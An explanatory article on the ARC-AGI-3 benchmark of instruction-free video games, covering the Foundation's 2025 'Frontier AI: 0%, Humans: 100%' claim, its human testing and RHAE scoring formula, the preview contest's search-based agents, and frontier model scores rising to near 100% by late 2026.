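# The ARC-AGI-3 preview and its claim that AI agents fail at games humans solve

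## What the July 2025 preview contained and claimed

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems on small video games that come without instructions. It is published by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. On July 17, 2025, the Foundation released three of the games as a preview and reported the result as "Frontier AI: 0%, Humans: 100%", where frontier AI means the most capable general AI models of the day. The full benchmark followed on March 25, 2026 with 135 games, and frontier models scored under 1% on it at launch. By September 2026, ARC Prize had reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% under one of its two test set-ups and 99.9% under the other.

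### The Foundation and its earlier puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation in 2024, and Greg Kamradt is its president. The idea behind its tests comes from Chollet's 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a chess program's ability to beat every human is weak evidence of intelligence, because the program may have needed millions of practice games, or a programmer may have written the strategy in. Following the same idea, the Foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can learn any skill a human can, and just as efficiently.

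Chollet published a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, alongside the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule. Solving them requires only notions such as object, shape and small number, which children typically have before the age of four, and no language or factual knowledge. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call these notions Core Knowledge in *ARC Prize 2025*. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but made the rules harder, so an average puzzle took people about 300 seconds instead of 30.

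In *Measuring AGI*, a talk from the month before the preview, Kamradt (2025) explained why the Foundation was leaving this format. A static puzzle gives the solver everything it needs, so the solver never has to look for information, decide what to try first or work out the aim. A game can require all of that, but a famous game is a poor test of learning. AI models were already playing Pokémon in public demonstrations, but Kamradt pointed out that their training data was full of Pokémon. The developers of earlier Atari-playing systems also knew the games in advance and could build useful strategies into their programs. Kamradt's solution was a hundred games that neither the AI system nor its developer had seen.

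The Foundation later added another reason in *ARC-AGI-3*, arguing that frontier models had probably trained on many puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and 2. For instance, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning although nobody had given it the code.

### What a player sees and does

Every game in ARC-AGI-3 is a 64-by-64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. A person sees the grid as a picture, while an AI agent (a program that chooses its own moves) receives it through an interface that encodes each colour as a number from 0 to 15, according to ARC Prize's documentation. An action is one move that the game registers, either a press of one of a handful of keys or a click on a cell. Nothing happens between actions, so quick reflexes don't help and players can take time to think without penalty.

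A game consists of successive levels, each adding something new to what the player learned in earlier ones. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. In the preview, players also couldn't easily tell which actions a game accepted, and after complaints the Foundation promised to display them. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes how little feedback the player gets. The player learns that a level is complete when the next one appears. A bar on the screen counts down the remaining steps, and the level restarts when none are left. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

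The games have deliberately meaningless names so that players get no hints from them. The three public games differed considerably in what players had to do.

| Game | Controls | What the player has to achieve | Levels in the 2025 preview | Levels in the 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ls20 | Four direction keys | Carry a symbol through a maze, change it until it matches a target, and bring it there | 8 | 7 |
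| ft09 | Clicks | Recolour a grid until it fits the patterns on the screen, which sometimes overlap | 10 | 6 |
| vc33 | Clicks | Shift volume between containers until blocks stand at marked heights | 9 | 7 |

Level counts matter when comparing results across the two years because the Foundation kept the names of the games but revised their content. A score on ls20 from July 2025 and one from 2026 therefore refer to different versions. The controls also differ between games. The player has four possible actions at any moment in ls20 but 4,096 in the clicking games, one for every cell, and most of those do nothing.

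The game ls20 best shows what "no instructions" means in practice. Its opening screen shows a dark grey area with walls and gaps, clearly some kind of maze. A row of small purple dots is in the top left corner, and three red squares are in the top right. There are also a few small white, blue and orange figures, including one inside a black box near the top and another in the bottom left corner. Any of them might be the player's piece. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, showed this screen to ChatGPT, which listed the objects well enough but picked the wrong one as the player and mistook the red squares for the buttons of a computer window.

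A person starts by pressing a key to see what happens. One block moves, so that is the player's piece. The purple dots begin to disappear, so they are probably a supply of moves, and the red squares most likely stand for the player's three lives. Walls stop the block, as in an ordinary maze, and the black box looks like the exit, but walking there does nothing. The player has to notice that the box contains a symbol, that the figure in the corner of the screen is a similar symbol in the wrong form, and that stepping on a certain object in the maze changes the one in the corner. Kamradt called the game Locksmith in his talk, which reveals that the symbol in the corner is a key and the box is a lock it has to fit.

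With the right key, the player walks back to the exit and goes in. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026), researchers from Tufa Labs, which won the preview's contest for AI agents, recalled that their systems often reached the exit with a matching key and then stopped. One more move upward would have won the level, but it seemed to lead outside the maze, so the systems ruled it out. One of the researchers remarked that a person would just try it.

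The first level is designed to be an easy introduction. The Foundation calculated that random key presses win the 2026 version of it about once in 355 tries. The second level adds objects that refill the supply of moves. In the third, the key must also match in colour, and by the eighth the player can see only part of the maze.

### What the Foundation claimed

The line "Frontier AI: 0%, Humans: 100%" combines two findings, that people can solve these games and that current AI does not. The Foundation concluded from them, on the preview's web page, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3*, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." The two findings and the conclusion rest on very different amounts of evidence.

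In the Foundation's usage, "Humans: 100%" normally means that at least some people solved every game, not that everyone who tried succeeded. The Foundation counted every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle as solvable by humans because at least two people had solved each one, and it applied the same rule to the games of 2026. When it later tested first-time players under controlled conditions, only about half of them finished the three preview games, according to figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The 100% is also partly a result of the Foundation's design rules, which required a game that people could pick up in under a minute and finish in five to ten. A game that defeated everybody would not have qualified.

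Most of the evidence about people came after the announcement. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), a review dated August 19, reports that over 1,200 people had played more than 3,900 games, or roughly three each. It says that most of them beat the games and that a few replayed them until they had found the shortest possible solution, but it gives no completion rate. Only first attempts show how fast someone learns, and the ARC Prize Foundation acknowledged that it could not be sure these were first attempts, because people could play anonymously before they logged in. It therefore excluded the data from official scoring and planned a controlled study instead. The players were also volunteers, and people who seek out puzzle games on an AI research site are probably better at them than most.

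The evidence for "Frontier AI: 0%" is even weaker. The Foundation did not publish which models it had tested, and neither the preview's web page nor the August review gives the prompts, the number of attempts or the harness, the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers. The harness can matter a great deal in a game that runs to hundreds of moves, because a model that has no record of what it tried ten moves ago will struggle however capable it is.

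It is also unclear whether the zero means that no model finished a game or that none finished even a single level. In August the Foundation conceded that it had used terms loosely and promised to distinguish between games completed, levels completed and score. These measures can differ. In the contest that ran alongside the preview, one agent built on a language model completed five levels without finishing a game.

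Almost immediately, Zhiqing Sun, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company's new ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser, could already solve the first game. The Decoder's article *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs* covered Sun's post and noted that an entry of unknown origin on the public leaderboard had beaten a game, but its reporter could not establish whether the entry was OpenAI's. A single post about one public game is too little to overturn the claim, and the Foundation's August review does not address the post. But if Sun was right, the zero score was already out of date in the week the Foundation announced it, or it held only for models without ChatGPT agent's tools.

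The conclusion about AGI is that if AGI means learning as efficiently as people do, and people can learn these games while an AI system cannot, then that system is not an AGI. The logic is sound, and one good counterexample would be enough to rule a system out. But the argument depends on the zero score reflecting the models' abilities, and a poorly designed harness could also produce a zero. In an interview after the 2026 launch, Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI, the ARC Prize Foundation Built a Game Studio*, Kamradt called the argument a falsifiable claim and said that one day it would no longer be true.

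The project's public statements differed on what solving ARC-AGI-3 would prove. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for the project, told Push to Talk that a solved ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that AGI had arrived, and that only an unsolved one proves anything. But the preview's web page presented ARC-AGI-3 as the first test to measure human-like intelligence in AI, and said the world could declare AGI once a system learned as efficiently as humans. A reader in July 2025 could reasonably have concluded that a perfect score would mean AGI had arrived.

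### From three games to 135

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* described the contest accompanying the preview as an informal event for trying out the Foundation's tools and gathering reactions. The Foundation never presented the preview as a finished test. Three more games stayed hidden until the contest ended.

In his talk, Kamradt said the full version would have about 120 games by the first quarter of 2026, with about 40 public games for practice. The preview's web page gave a total of about 100 and a launch in 2026. The Foundation launched the full version with 135 games on March 25, 2026, after hiring eleven developers and replacing Unity, a commercial game engine, with a simpler one of its own. Of these games, 25 are public, including new versions of ls20, ft09 and vc33. The rest are in two hidden sets of 55, one for testing commercial models and the other for the prize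 competition. ARC Prize's launch post, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), refers to "hundreds" of games instead of 135. The larger figure may include rejected candidates, since the Foundation had tested 414 games on people before choosing the final set.

The post also repeated the previous July's slogan with only the AI score changed: humans 100%, frontier AI 0.26%. This time, the Foundation's technical paper named the models and included the prompt they received.

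## How human and AI play are measured

The "100%" for humans and the "0.26%" for AI in the Foundation's launch slogan come from different measurements. The human figure is the share of games that at least two test players finished. The AI figure is an efficiency score, which falls when an agent uses more actions than a reference player, so an agent can finish a game and still score low. The Decoder's news report on the launch, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, said that humans and machines "aren't measured on the same scale".

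### How the Foundation tested people

For the full benchmark, the Foundation replaced the preview's web players, whose data ARC Prize had left out of its scoring, with paid testers in a room. ARC Prize held sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco every Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The testers were members of the public, and 486 of them made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. (A later post by the Foundation gives 458 people and doesn't explain the difference.)

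A session lasted 90 minutes. Each tester received $115 to $140 for taking part, plus $5 for every game they finished. Staff asked testers to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game, and the attempt ended after 30. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Testers had one attempt at each game. They could restart their current level but couldn't return to one they had finished.

According to ARC Prize, testers received the same short prompt as the AI models and knew which actions each game accepted. Nobody told them that the test had anything to do with AI. The prompt gave winning as the goal and did not mention using fewer actions. ARC Prize later pointed out that testers also had no scratch pad or computer code to help them.

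The Foundation excluded some weak performances from the data in two ways. It dropped a small group of testers who rushed through the games and abandoned hard ones to try more of the easy ones, apparently because they had misunderstood the $5 bonus. It also counted a session as an attempt only if it had more than 30 actions, which left out people who gave up sooner. Both rules make sense if the aim is to see how people play when they try, but they probably raise the completion rates.

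Ten people tried each game, and the game qualified if at least two of them, working independently, finished every level. If fewer did, the developer watched the replays to see where players got stuck, then revised the game. This is a low bar, because a game that only one person in ten can finish would still pass about a quarter of the time by chance. Nobody played all 135 games, and a typical tester got through about nine in a session. "Humans score 100%" therefore refers to the testers' combined results, as no individual earned that score.

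The Foundation's published results for the 25 public games cover 342 attempts. Testers finished the game in 145 of them (42%). All ten testers who played r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80. In 16 of the 25 games, at least five people finished. Players also failed at different points. In cd82, two of the 11 testers never got past the second level, while most of the others finished the game. In bp35, four testers reached the ninth and last level but did not finish it.

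### The three sets of games

The 25 public games have 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on an AI system that plays them. The Foundation uses these games to show people what the benchmark is like, and it deliberately made them easier and more fun than the hidden ones. It calls the hidden set for commercial models semi-private, because these models run on their makers' computers and each test carries a small risk of leaking the games. It guards the competition set more closely and calls it fully private.

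The hidden games also use different mechanics from the public ones, so that practice on the public set helps as little as possible. The Foundation doesn't accept public-set scores on its official leaderboard. To show how little such a score can mean, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

Results differ between the public and hidden games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports an official score of 7.8% for its model GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 13.3% on the public games with the same harness. The hidden games are also harder for people, so the 42% completion rate probably overstates how often testers finished them.

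### From actions to a score

The official score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). It measures how few actions a player needs when first playing a game. Thinking and tool calls are not counted. The Foundation wanted a single quantity that it could count the same way for people and machines, and that would penalise an agent for finding the solution by trying everything. It took the idea from robot navigation, where researchers judge a robot by whether it arrives and how long its route is.

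ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines each level's human baseline as the action count of the upper-median player among those who finished the level. If four or five people finish, the baseline is the third-lowest count. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a harness that shows models the games as pictures, lists the baseline totals for the public games, which range from 171 actions for cd82 to 1,843 for wa30.

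To score a level, the Foundation divides the baseline by the agent's number of actions and squares the result:

level score = (baseline actions ÷ agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An agent that matches the baseline gets 1, and an agent that takes twice as many actions gets 0.25. An unfinished level gets 0. According to the methodology page, a level can earn at most 1.15, and the formula that Han and colleagues give for the official scoring program applies this cap after squaring. An agent therefore reaches the maximum with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer doesn't raise its score. On its own, the Foundation's description of the maximum as "1.15x human baseline" could mean that the cap applies before squaring, which would make the highest level score 1.32.

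The game score is an average of the level scores, weighted by level number, so the easy opening level counts least. An agent that doesn't finish the game can't score more than the completed levels' share of the total weight. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15, so an agent that completes only the first four gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however few actions it used. An agent that finishes can get at most 100%, so extra credit on quick levels can only make up for slow ones. The total score is the unweighted average of all the game scores.

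Suppose an agent completes three levels of a five-level game:

| Level | Weight | Baseline actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 4 | – | Not finished | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | – | Not finished | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | | | 1.62 |

The agent's score for the game is 1.62/15, or 10.8%, although it completed three of the five levels. If it had matched the baseline on all three, it would have scored 40%.

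The 100 actions on level 3 are also the most the agent could have used in an official test. The Foundation stops an agent after five times the human number of actions on a level, because a full run with an expensive model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. It concedes that this may lower scores somewhat. Han and colleagues found a modest effect when they tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, giving it pictures instead of number grids. The model scored 47.3% under the official limits, which also include a maximum of 12 hours per game, and 51.7% with up to 2,000 actions and 48 hours per game.

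Suppose a person finishes every level of every game but always needs 1.5 times as many actions as the baseline. Each level scores (1/1.5)², or 0.44, so the person's total is about 44%. The same person would count as completely successful under the measure behind "Humans: 100%".

The Foundation compares players level by level because the levels differ so much in length. In vc33, the first level takes fewer than five actions and the sixth takes about 50, so the long levels would dominate a simple total. Scoring each level separately also limits how much one bad level can lower the result. In one of Han and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol finished ls20 in 1,135 actions, against a baseline total of 776. Squaring the ratio of the totals would have given it 47%, but the official method gave it 75%.

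It is hard to tell from a very low score what an agent did. For instance, an agent would average 0.26% over the 55 semi-private games if it finished the first level of three six-level games at the human pace and did nothing else. It would get the same score for finishing the first level of a dozen such games with twice the baseline number of actions.

### The change of April 2026

The Foundation revised the formula on April 14, 2026, less than three weeks after the launch. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the baseline for each level changed from the second-best player's action count to the median player's, and the maximum level score rose from 1 to 1.15.

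ARC Prize said it changed the baseline because of luck. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and those who guessed wrong could no longer match the lowest action count, however well they played afterwards. If the second-best player had guessed right, everyone who guessed wrong lost points. The higher maximum addressed a different problem, which was that a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100% under the old rules.

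The Foundation estimated that the changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI, but the effect on a particular system depends on its score. The Foundation also revised 15 of the public games that day, and *Workspace Optimization* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, calculated that their baselines rose from 9,215 to 10,253 actions in total, or 11.3%. That increase reflects both the new rule and the revised games. If every baseline rose by that much, squaring would increase the score for a slow level by about 24%. This would make almost no difference to a system that scores 0.3%, but it could raise a score of 40% to nearly 50%.

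The new baseline changes least on the levels that most people fail to finish. When only two or three players finish a level, the upper-median player is also the second-best player, so the old and new rules give the same result. This happened on the last level of five public games, and the last level carries the most weight.

The new maximum also slightly changed the meaning of a perfect score. In a five-level game, an agent that earns the maximum on the first four levels can take almost 20% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100%. The Foundation says 100% means that an AI system matched or beat the median player's efficiency on every level, but this doesn't always hold.

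### Objections to the human baseline

Some critics objected that the testers, having signed up for the sessions, were puzzle enthusiasts. The Foundation says it did not select them for puzzle-solving experience or ability, and that they varied in age, education, income and occupation. Chollet replied that many of the testers were unemployed or underemployed, and that many other AI benchmarks compare machines with people who have PhDs. His reply makes it unlikely that the testers were an elite group, but people willing to spend 90 minutes at a testing centre in San Francisco are not a random sample of humanity. The Foundation calls the group that tested each game "small" and "uncontrolled".

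The baseline for each level also leaves out everyone who failed that level, whereas an AI system that fails it gets a zero. For the last level of bp35, the baseline is based on two of the 14 people who tried the game. The baseline therefore represents a typical successful player, who is probably better than a typical player.

When the baseline was still the second-best player, Chollet argued that matching it was very achievable because even the best testers used far more actions than necessary. Later results support his claim that human play left room for improvement. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the newer median baseline on 96% of levels. But this doesn't answer the objection about the people who failed, because a baseline can be far from perfect play and still be beyond most people.

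Squaring drew complaints because it heavily penalizes players who win slowly, and nobody had asked them to be quick. The Foundation argues that without squaring, an agent that needed twice as many actions as a person would still score 50%, which would make mediocre play look close to human play. Chollet added that the formula was meant to discount brute force and reward progress on the harder levels. Squaring does serve that purpose, but it makes mid-range scores hard to interpret. A score of 40% can come from a slow player who finished every level or a quick one who got stuck, so readers also need to know how many levels the player completed.

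Critics also said that humans score 100% by definition, and the Foundation's selection rule does guarantee that score. According to The Decoder, Chollet holds that a general intelligence should be able to handle any new task that ordinary people can manage without help. On that view, showing that some ordinary people can finish each game is enough. But the 100% doesn't show how well a typical person would do under the rules that apply to AI.

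In July 2026, OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. It did not explain its calculation, and it had an interest in a low human score because it was defending its own model's results in the same post. The published data still make the estimate plausible. Exactly ten people tried five of the public games, and the Foundation lists how far each of them got. Even if they had matched the baseline on every level they completed, their unfinished levels would have limited their average score to about 67%. Many of them must have been slower than the baseline, since it is a median.

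If OpenAI's estimate is right, people score about 48% on the same scale on which frontier models scored under 1% at launch. This comparison probably still favors people a little, because the published logs cover the public games, while the models' launch scores come from the harder semi-private set.

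## Why the first agents failed

The Foundation published no details of the tests behind "Frontier AI: 0%", so the first detailed record of how AI agents play these games comes from the preview's contest. ARC Prize offered $7,500 in prizes. Developers could practise on the three public games, but ARC Prize ranked their agents on three hidden ones (sp80, lp85 and as66). It tested eight of the 12 submissions on the hidden games.

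The agent that completed the most levels won, and the number of actions only broke ties. Rudakov and colleagues, who took part, report that each run could last eight hours at ten actions per second. That allowed 96,000 actions per game, while people typically need a few hundred. The rules therefore favoured agents that could act quickly and keep trying.

### Agents that searched

ARC Prize published results for seven of the agents:

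| Agent | Method | Levels completed | Games completed | Actions | Contest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Learns which actions change the screen | 18 | 2 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Maps visited states and learns to rank actions | 13 | 1 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Maps visited states without learning | 12 | 0 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random actions guided by rules | 11 | 1 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
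| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 0 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play and a language model that analyses video | 5 | 0 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
| Tomas Engine | Language model, crashed often | 1 | 0 | 79 | 3.70% |

The winner, StochasticGoose, completed 18 of the 25 hidden levels. Dries Smit of Tufa Labs built it around a small convolutional network, a neural network that detects local patterns in images. Tufa Labs' *ARC-AGI Challenge 3*, the description that accompanies the code, explains that the network estimates how likely each possible action is to change the current screen, whether the action is a key press or a click on one of the 4,096 cells. The agent then picks an action at random, favouring those with high estimates, and checks whether the screen changed. It stores up to 200,000 of these results and keeps training the network on them as it plays. In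 vc33, it clicked nearly 350 times without effect before it learned which parts of the screen responded.

The network predicts whether an action will have an effect, but not whether it will help, and nothing in the agent represents a goal. The Foundation designed the levels so that players must build on what they learned earlier in the game, but the agent clears its memory and resets the network at every new level.

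Will Dick's Blind Squirrel came second. It builds a map of the screens it has seen, linked by actions, and drops actions that lead in circles or change nothing. When it completes a level, it labels the screens on the map by their distance from the finish, then trains a small network on these labels to judge which actions are likely to lead towards the next success. This gives it a rough measure of progress, which StochasticGoose lacks, but only after it has found a first solution by chance.

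Rudakov and colleagues came third with Explore It Till You Solve It, which does no learning. Their agent divides the screen into patches of a single colour and treats each patch as one thing to click, which shortens the list of possible clicks. It ignores the bar that counts down the remaining steps, because otherwise the same position would look new every time. It sorts the patches into five groups by size, shape and colour, with those most likely to be buttons first.

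The agent then tries an untested action from the first group. If the current position has none left, it takes the shortest known route to a position that does. Once it has tried every reachable action in that group, it moves on to the next.

The agent completed 12 hidden levels in the contest, where a bug could trap it in a loop of restarting the level. In five later runs, Rudakov and colleagues recorded a median of 16 hidden levels and 14 public ones. An agent with no representation of a game's goal could thus complete 30 of the preview's 52 levels. It struggled when there were too many positions to visit, for instance from the third level of ls20 onwards, where the colour of the key starts to matter. Each such property multiplies the number of positions.

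### Levels completed and efficiency

Fluxonian had the best score of the agents built on language models. It used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to look at the screen and write Python code that played the game. Since it had to wait for the model before each action, it took only about 4,000 actions per game. It scored 8.04%, higher than Blind Squirrel's 6.71%, even though it completed five levels and Blind Squirrel completed 13.

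The contest score measured efficiency. For each completed level, ARC Prize compared the agent's number of actions with the human number, then averaged the results across each game's levels and across the three games. Calculating back from the published scores gives an average efficiency on completed levels of about 40% of the human level for Fluxonian, 18% for StochasticGoose and 13% for Blind Squirrel. This comparison somewhat favors Fluxonian because it completed only a few levels, which were probably the easiest ones.

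When Rudakov and colleagues gave a completely random player the same 4,000 actions per game, it completed six hidden levels, one more than Fluxonian. They concluded that the language model did worse than chance. This is thin evidence because the gap is a single level and Fluxonian's result comes from one official run. Counting levels also ignores how quickly an agent completed them. But the result shows that completing five levels in the preview didn't prove an agent understood the games.

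These scores can't be compared with the later RHAE scores, which square the efficiency ratio and give later levels more weight. A level that took ten times the human number of actions scored 10% in the contest but would score 1% under RHAE. Tomas Engine's 3.70% is exactly what an agent would get for completing only the first level of a nine-level game at the human pace. Under RHAE, the same performance would score 0.74%, because the first level of such a game carries only 1/45 of the weight. The contest also used different games and provisional human data, and it didn't stop agents after five times the human number of actions. StochasticGoose's 12.58% is therefore not evidence that it played better than the frontier models tested for the launch in March 2026, which scored under 1%.

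### Making the games harder to search

In its August review, ARC Prize conceded that some preview games were "too friendly to random search". The problem varied by game. With 4,000 actions per game, Rudakov and colleagues' agent completed ten hidden levels, seven of them in as66. Brute force also caused practical problems because recordings of some runs grew to tens of gigabytes.

For the full benchmark, the Foundation required that a player choosing actions at random win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. If a try lasts 50 actions, 10,000 tries take 500,000 actions, about five times what the contest allowed per game. The requirement doesn't apply to the first level of each game, which is introductory. Otherwise the game ls20 would fail, since random play wins its first level once in 355 tries.

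According to ARC Prize's technical paper, the Foundation checks the limit with a program that starts from a level's opening position, tries the available actions and maps the positions they lead to, merging identical ones. The program uses this map to calculate how often a random player would win, or to set bounds on that figure if the map is too large to complete. In a separate test, a random player takes a million actions and must not complete any level after the first.

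These checks protect against purely random play, but StochasticGoose did not play purely at random. Suppose a level requires clicks on two particular cells in the right order. A random player has about one chance in 17 million of getting both right with its first two clicks, while an agent that has learned that only ten cells respond has one chance in 100. A level can therefore pass the random-play test easily and still be vulnerable to the kind of search that won the contest.

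Scoring by efficiency is the stronger defence, because every click the agent makes while finding out which cells respond counts against its score. In an interview with Tim Scarfe, the host of Machine Learning Street Talk, Smit explained why StochasticGoose's approach failed once the organisers added efficiency to the scoring.

Not everyone agrees that the public games are now safe from simple methods. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) examined all 25 and called every one "reachable" by strategies that require no intelligence, ten of them by a single blind step. Every game has at least six levels, so "reachable" in one step can't mean that the game was finished. The result therefore isn't evidence that simple strategies can finish the games, but it is another reason to rely on the hidden sets for testing.

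### Frontier models in spring 2026

For the launch in March 2026, the Foundation tested four frontier models on the 55 semi-private games, with no tools and only a short prompt. All four scored under 1%, but the exact figures differ between The Decoder's report at launch and ARC Prize's revised technical paper of April 20.

| Model | Company | Score reported at launch | Revised score, April 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
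| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok-4.20 | xAI | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The revised scores are better to use because they appeared six days after the Foundation changed the scoring rules, so they should be on the same scale as later results. But the new rules can't explain all the differences from the original scores, because they could only raise a model's score and GPT-5.4's fell. Something else must have changed too, perhaps the runs themselves.

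The ranking of the four models means little in either version, because a few opening levels more or less would change it.

Newer models did no better at first. By the start of May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 4.7 scored lower than its predecessor, but the gap is only about four opening levels.

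### What went wrong in the replays

Scores this low give almost no information about why the models failed, so the Foundation studied 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on the public games, along with the reasoning the models wrote as they played. Its staff wrote out a correct strategy for each game, then had two AI coding tools, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, compare the models' reasoning with that strategy and look for where the reasoning went wrong. They repeated the analysis across games and both models, and people checked the findings.

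The study has some weaknesses. ARC Prize calls one of its three patterns the most common but gives no counts for any of them. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the normal tests, so ARC Prize ran it again in a mode that prompted it to explain how it understood the game. Its explanations come from different runs than the ones that produced its official score.

In the most common pattern, the model noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to reproduce a picture shown in the top left corner. Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth action that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply the paint. But it never used the two keys together to turn the container the right way and then dip it, and it scored 0% on the game. According to ARC Prize, eight of the 11 people who tried cd82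 finished it.

The second pattern was mistaking a new game for a familiar one. In their reasoning, the models mentioned Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and several others. Such comparisons can be useful, and people presumably make them too. But GPT-5.5 took ls20, the maze with the key and the lock, for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. It assumed from a visual resemblance that the whole game worked like Breakout, spent its actions testing things that mattered only in Breakout, and also scored 0%.

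In the third pattern, a model completed a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. That level could be won despite the mistake, but the second required the player to push objects and match shapes. Opus 4.7 kept to its theory, decided that it had to click each target to fill it, and never recovered.

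People get stuck in the first two levels of ka59 too. Five of the ten human testers never got past the second level, including three who didn't finish the first. Three others finished the whole game.

The two models also tended to fail in different ways. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory and acted on it, even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 proposed more theories, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any. In ar25, where objects move as mirror images of each other, Opus 4.7 identified the mirroring by its fourth action and completed the first level. GPT-5.5 also identified the mirroring, but then suggested that the game might be Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi.

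### The part played by the test set-up

The Foundation presented these patterns as weaknesses in the models' ability to learn, but the harness caused part of the failure. In July 2026, OpenAI found that the harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and cut the oldest moves from long histories. A model that keeps losing its conclusions would probably behave as GPT-5.5 did in ar25, where it found the right idea and then started over. Forgetting is a less convincing explanation for Opus 4.7's play in ka59, where it held on to a wrong idea.

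A launch-day result in March had already suggested that the harness mattered. The AI company Symbolica reported in *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Opus 4.6 scored an unverified 36% on the easier public games using Symbolica's own harness.

The wording of the prompt may also have contributed. The original prompt told models that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn, but it didn't suggest using the reply to keep notes. The Foundation changed this around the start of June, when it tested Anthropic's next model. The new prompt explicitly invited models to pass information on to themselves, as ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The Foundation didn't retest the six earlier models because doing so would have cost an estimated $40,000, so their official scores still reflect the old prompt.

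## How scores rose from under 1% to 100%

The best verified score on the hidden semi-private games rose from 7.8% in July 2026 to 99.9% at the start of September. Better models explain part of the rise, and a change in how ARC Prize tested them explains much of the rest. Since September, ARC Prize has used two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets a model keep only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the model's maker built for long tasks, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning and summarise long histories.

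| Date (2026) | Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Standard | 30.2% |
| July 29 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | Standard | 49.8% |
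| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 97.5% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | Standard | 81.2% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 97.7% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 70.3% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 100% |

Most of the dates come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives one score per model without naming the harness. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the Foundation released the Standard scores for the last three models on December 4. Fable 5.2's 97.7% is presumably a Provider Adapter score, since it is well above the model's Standard score.

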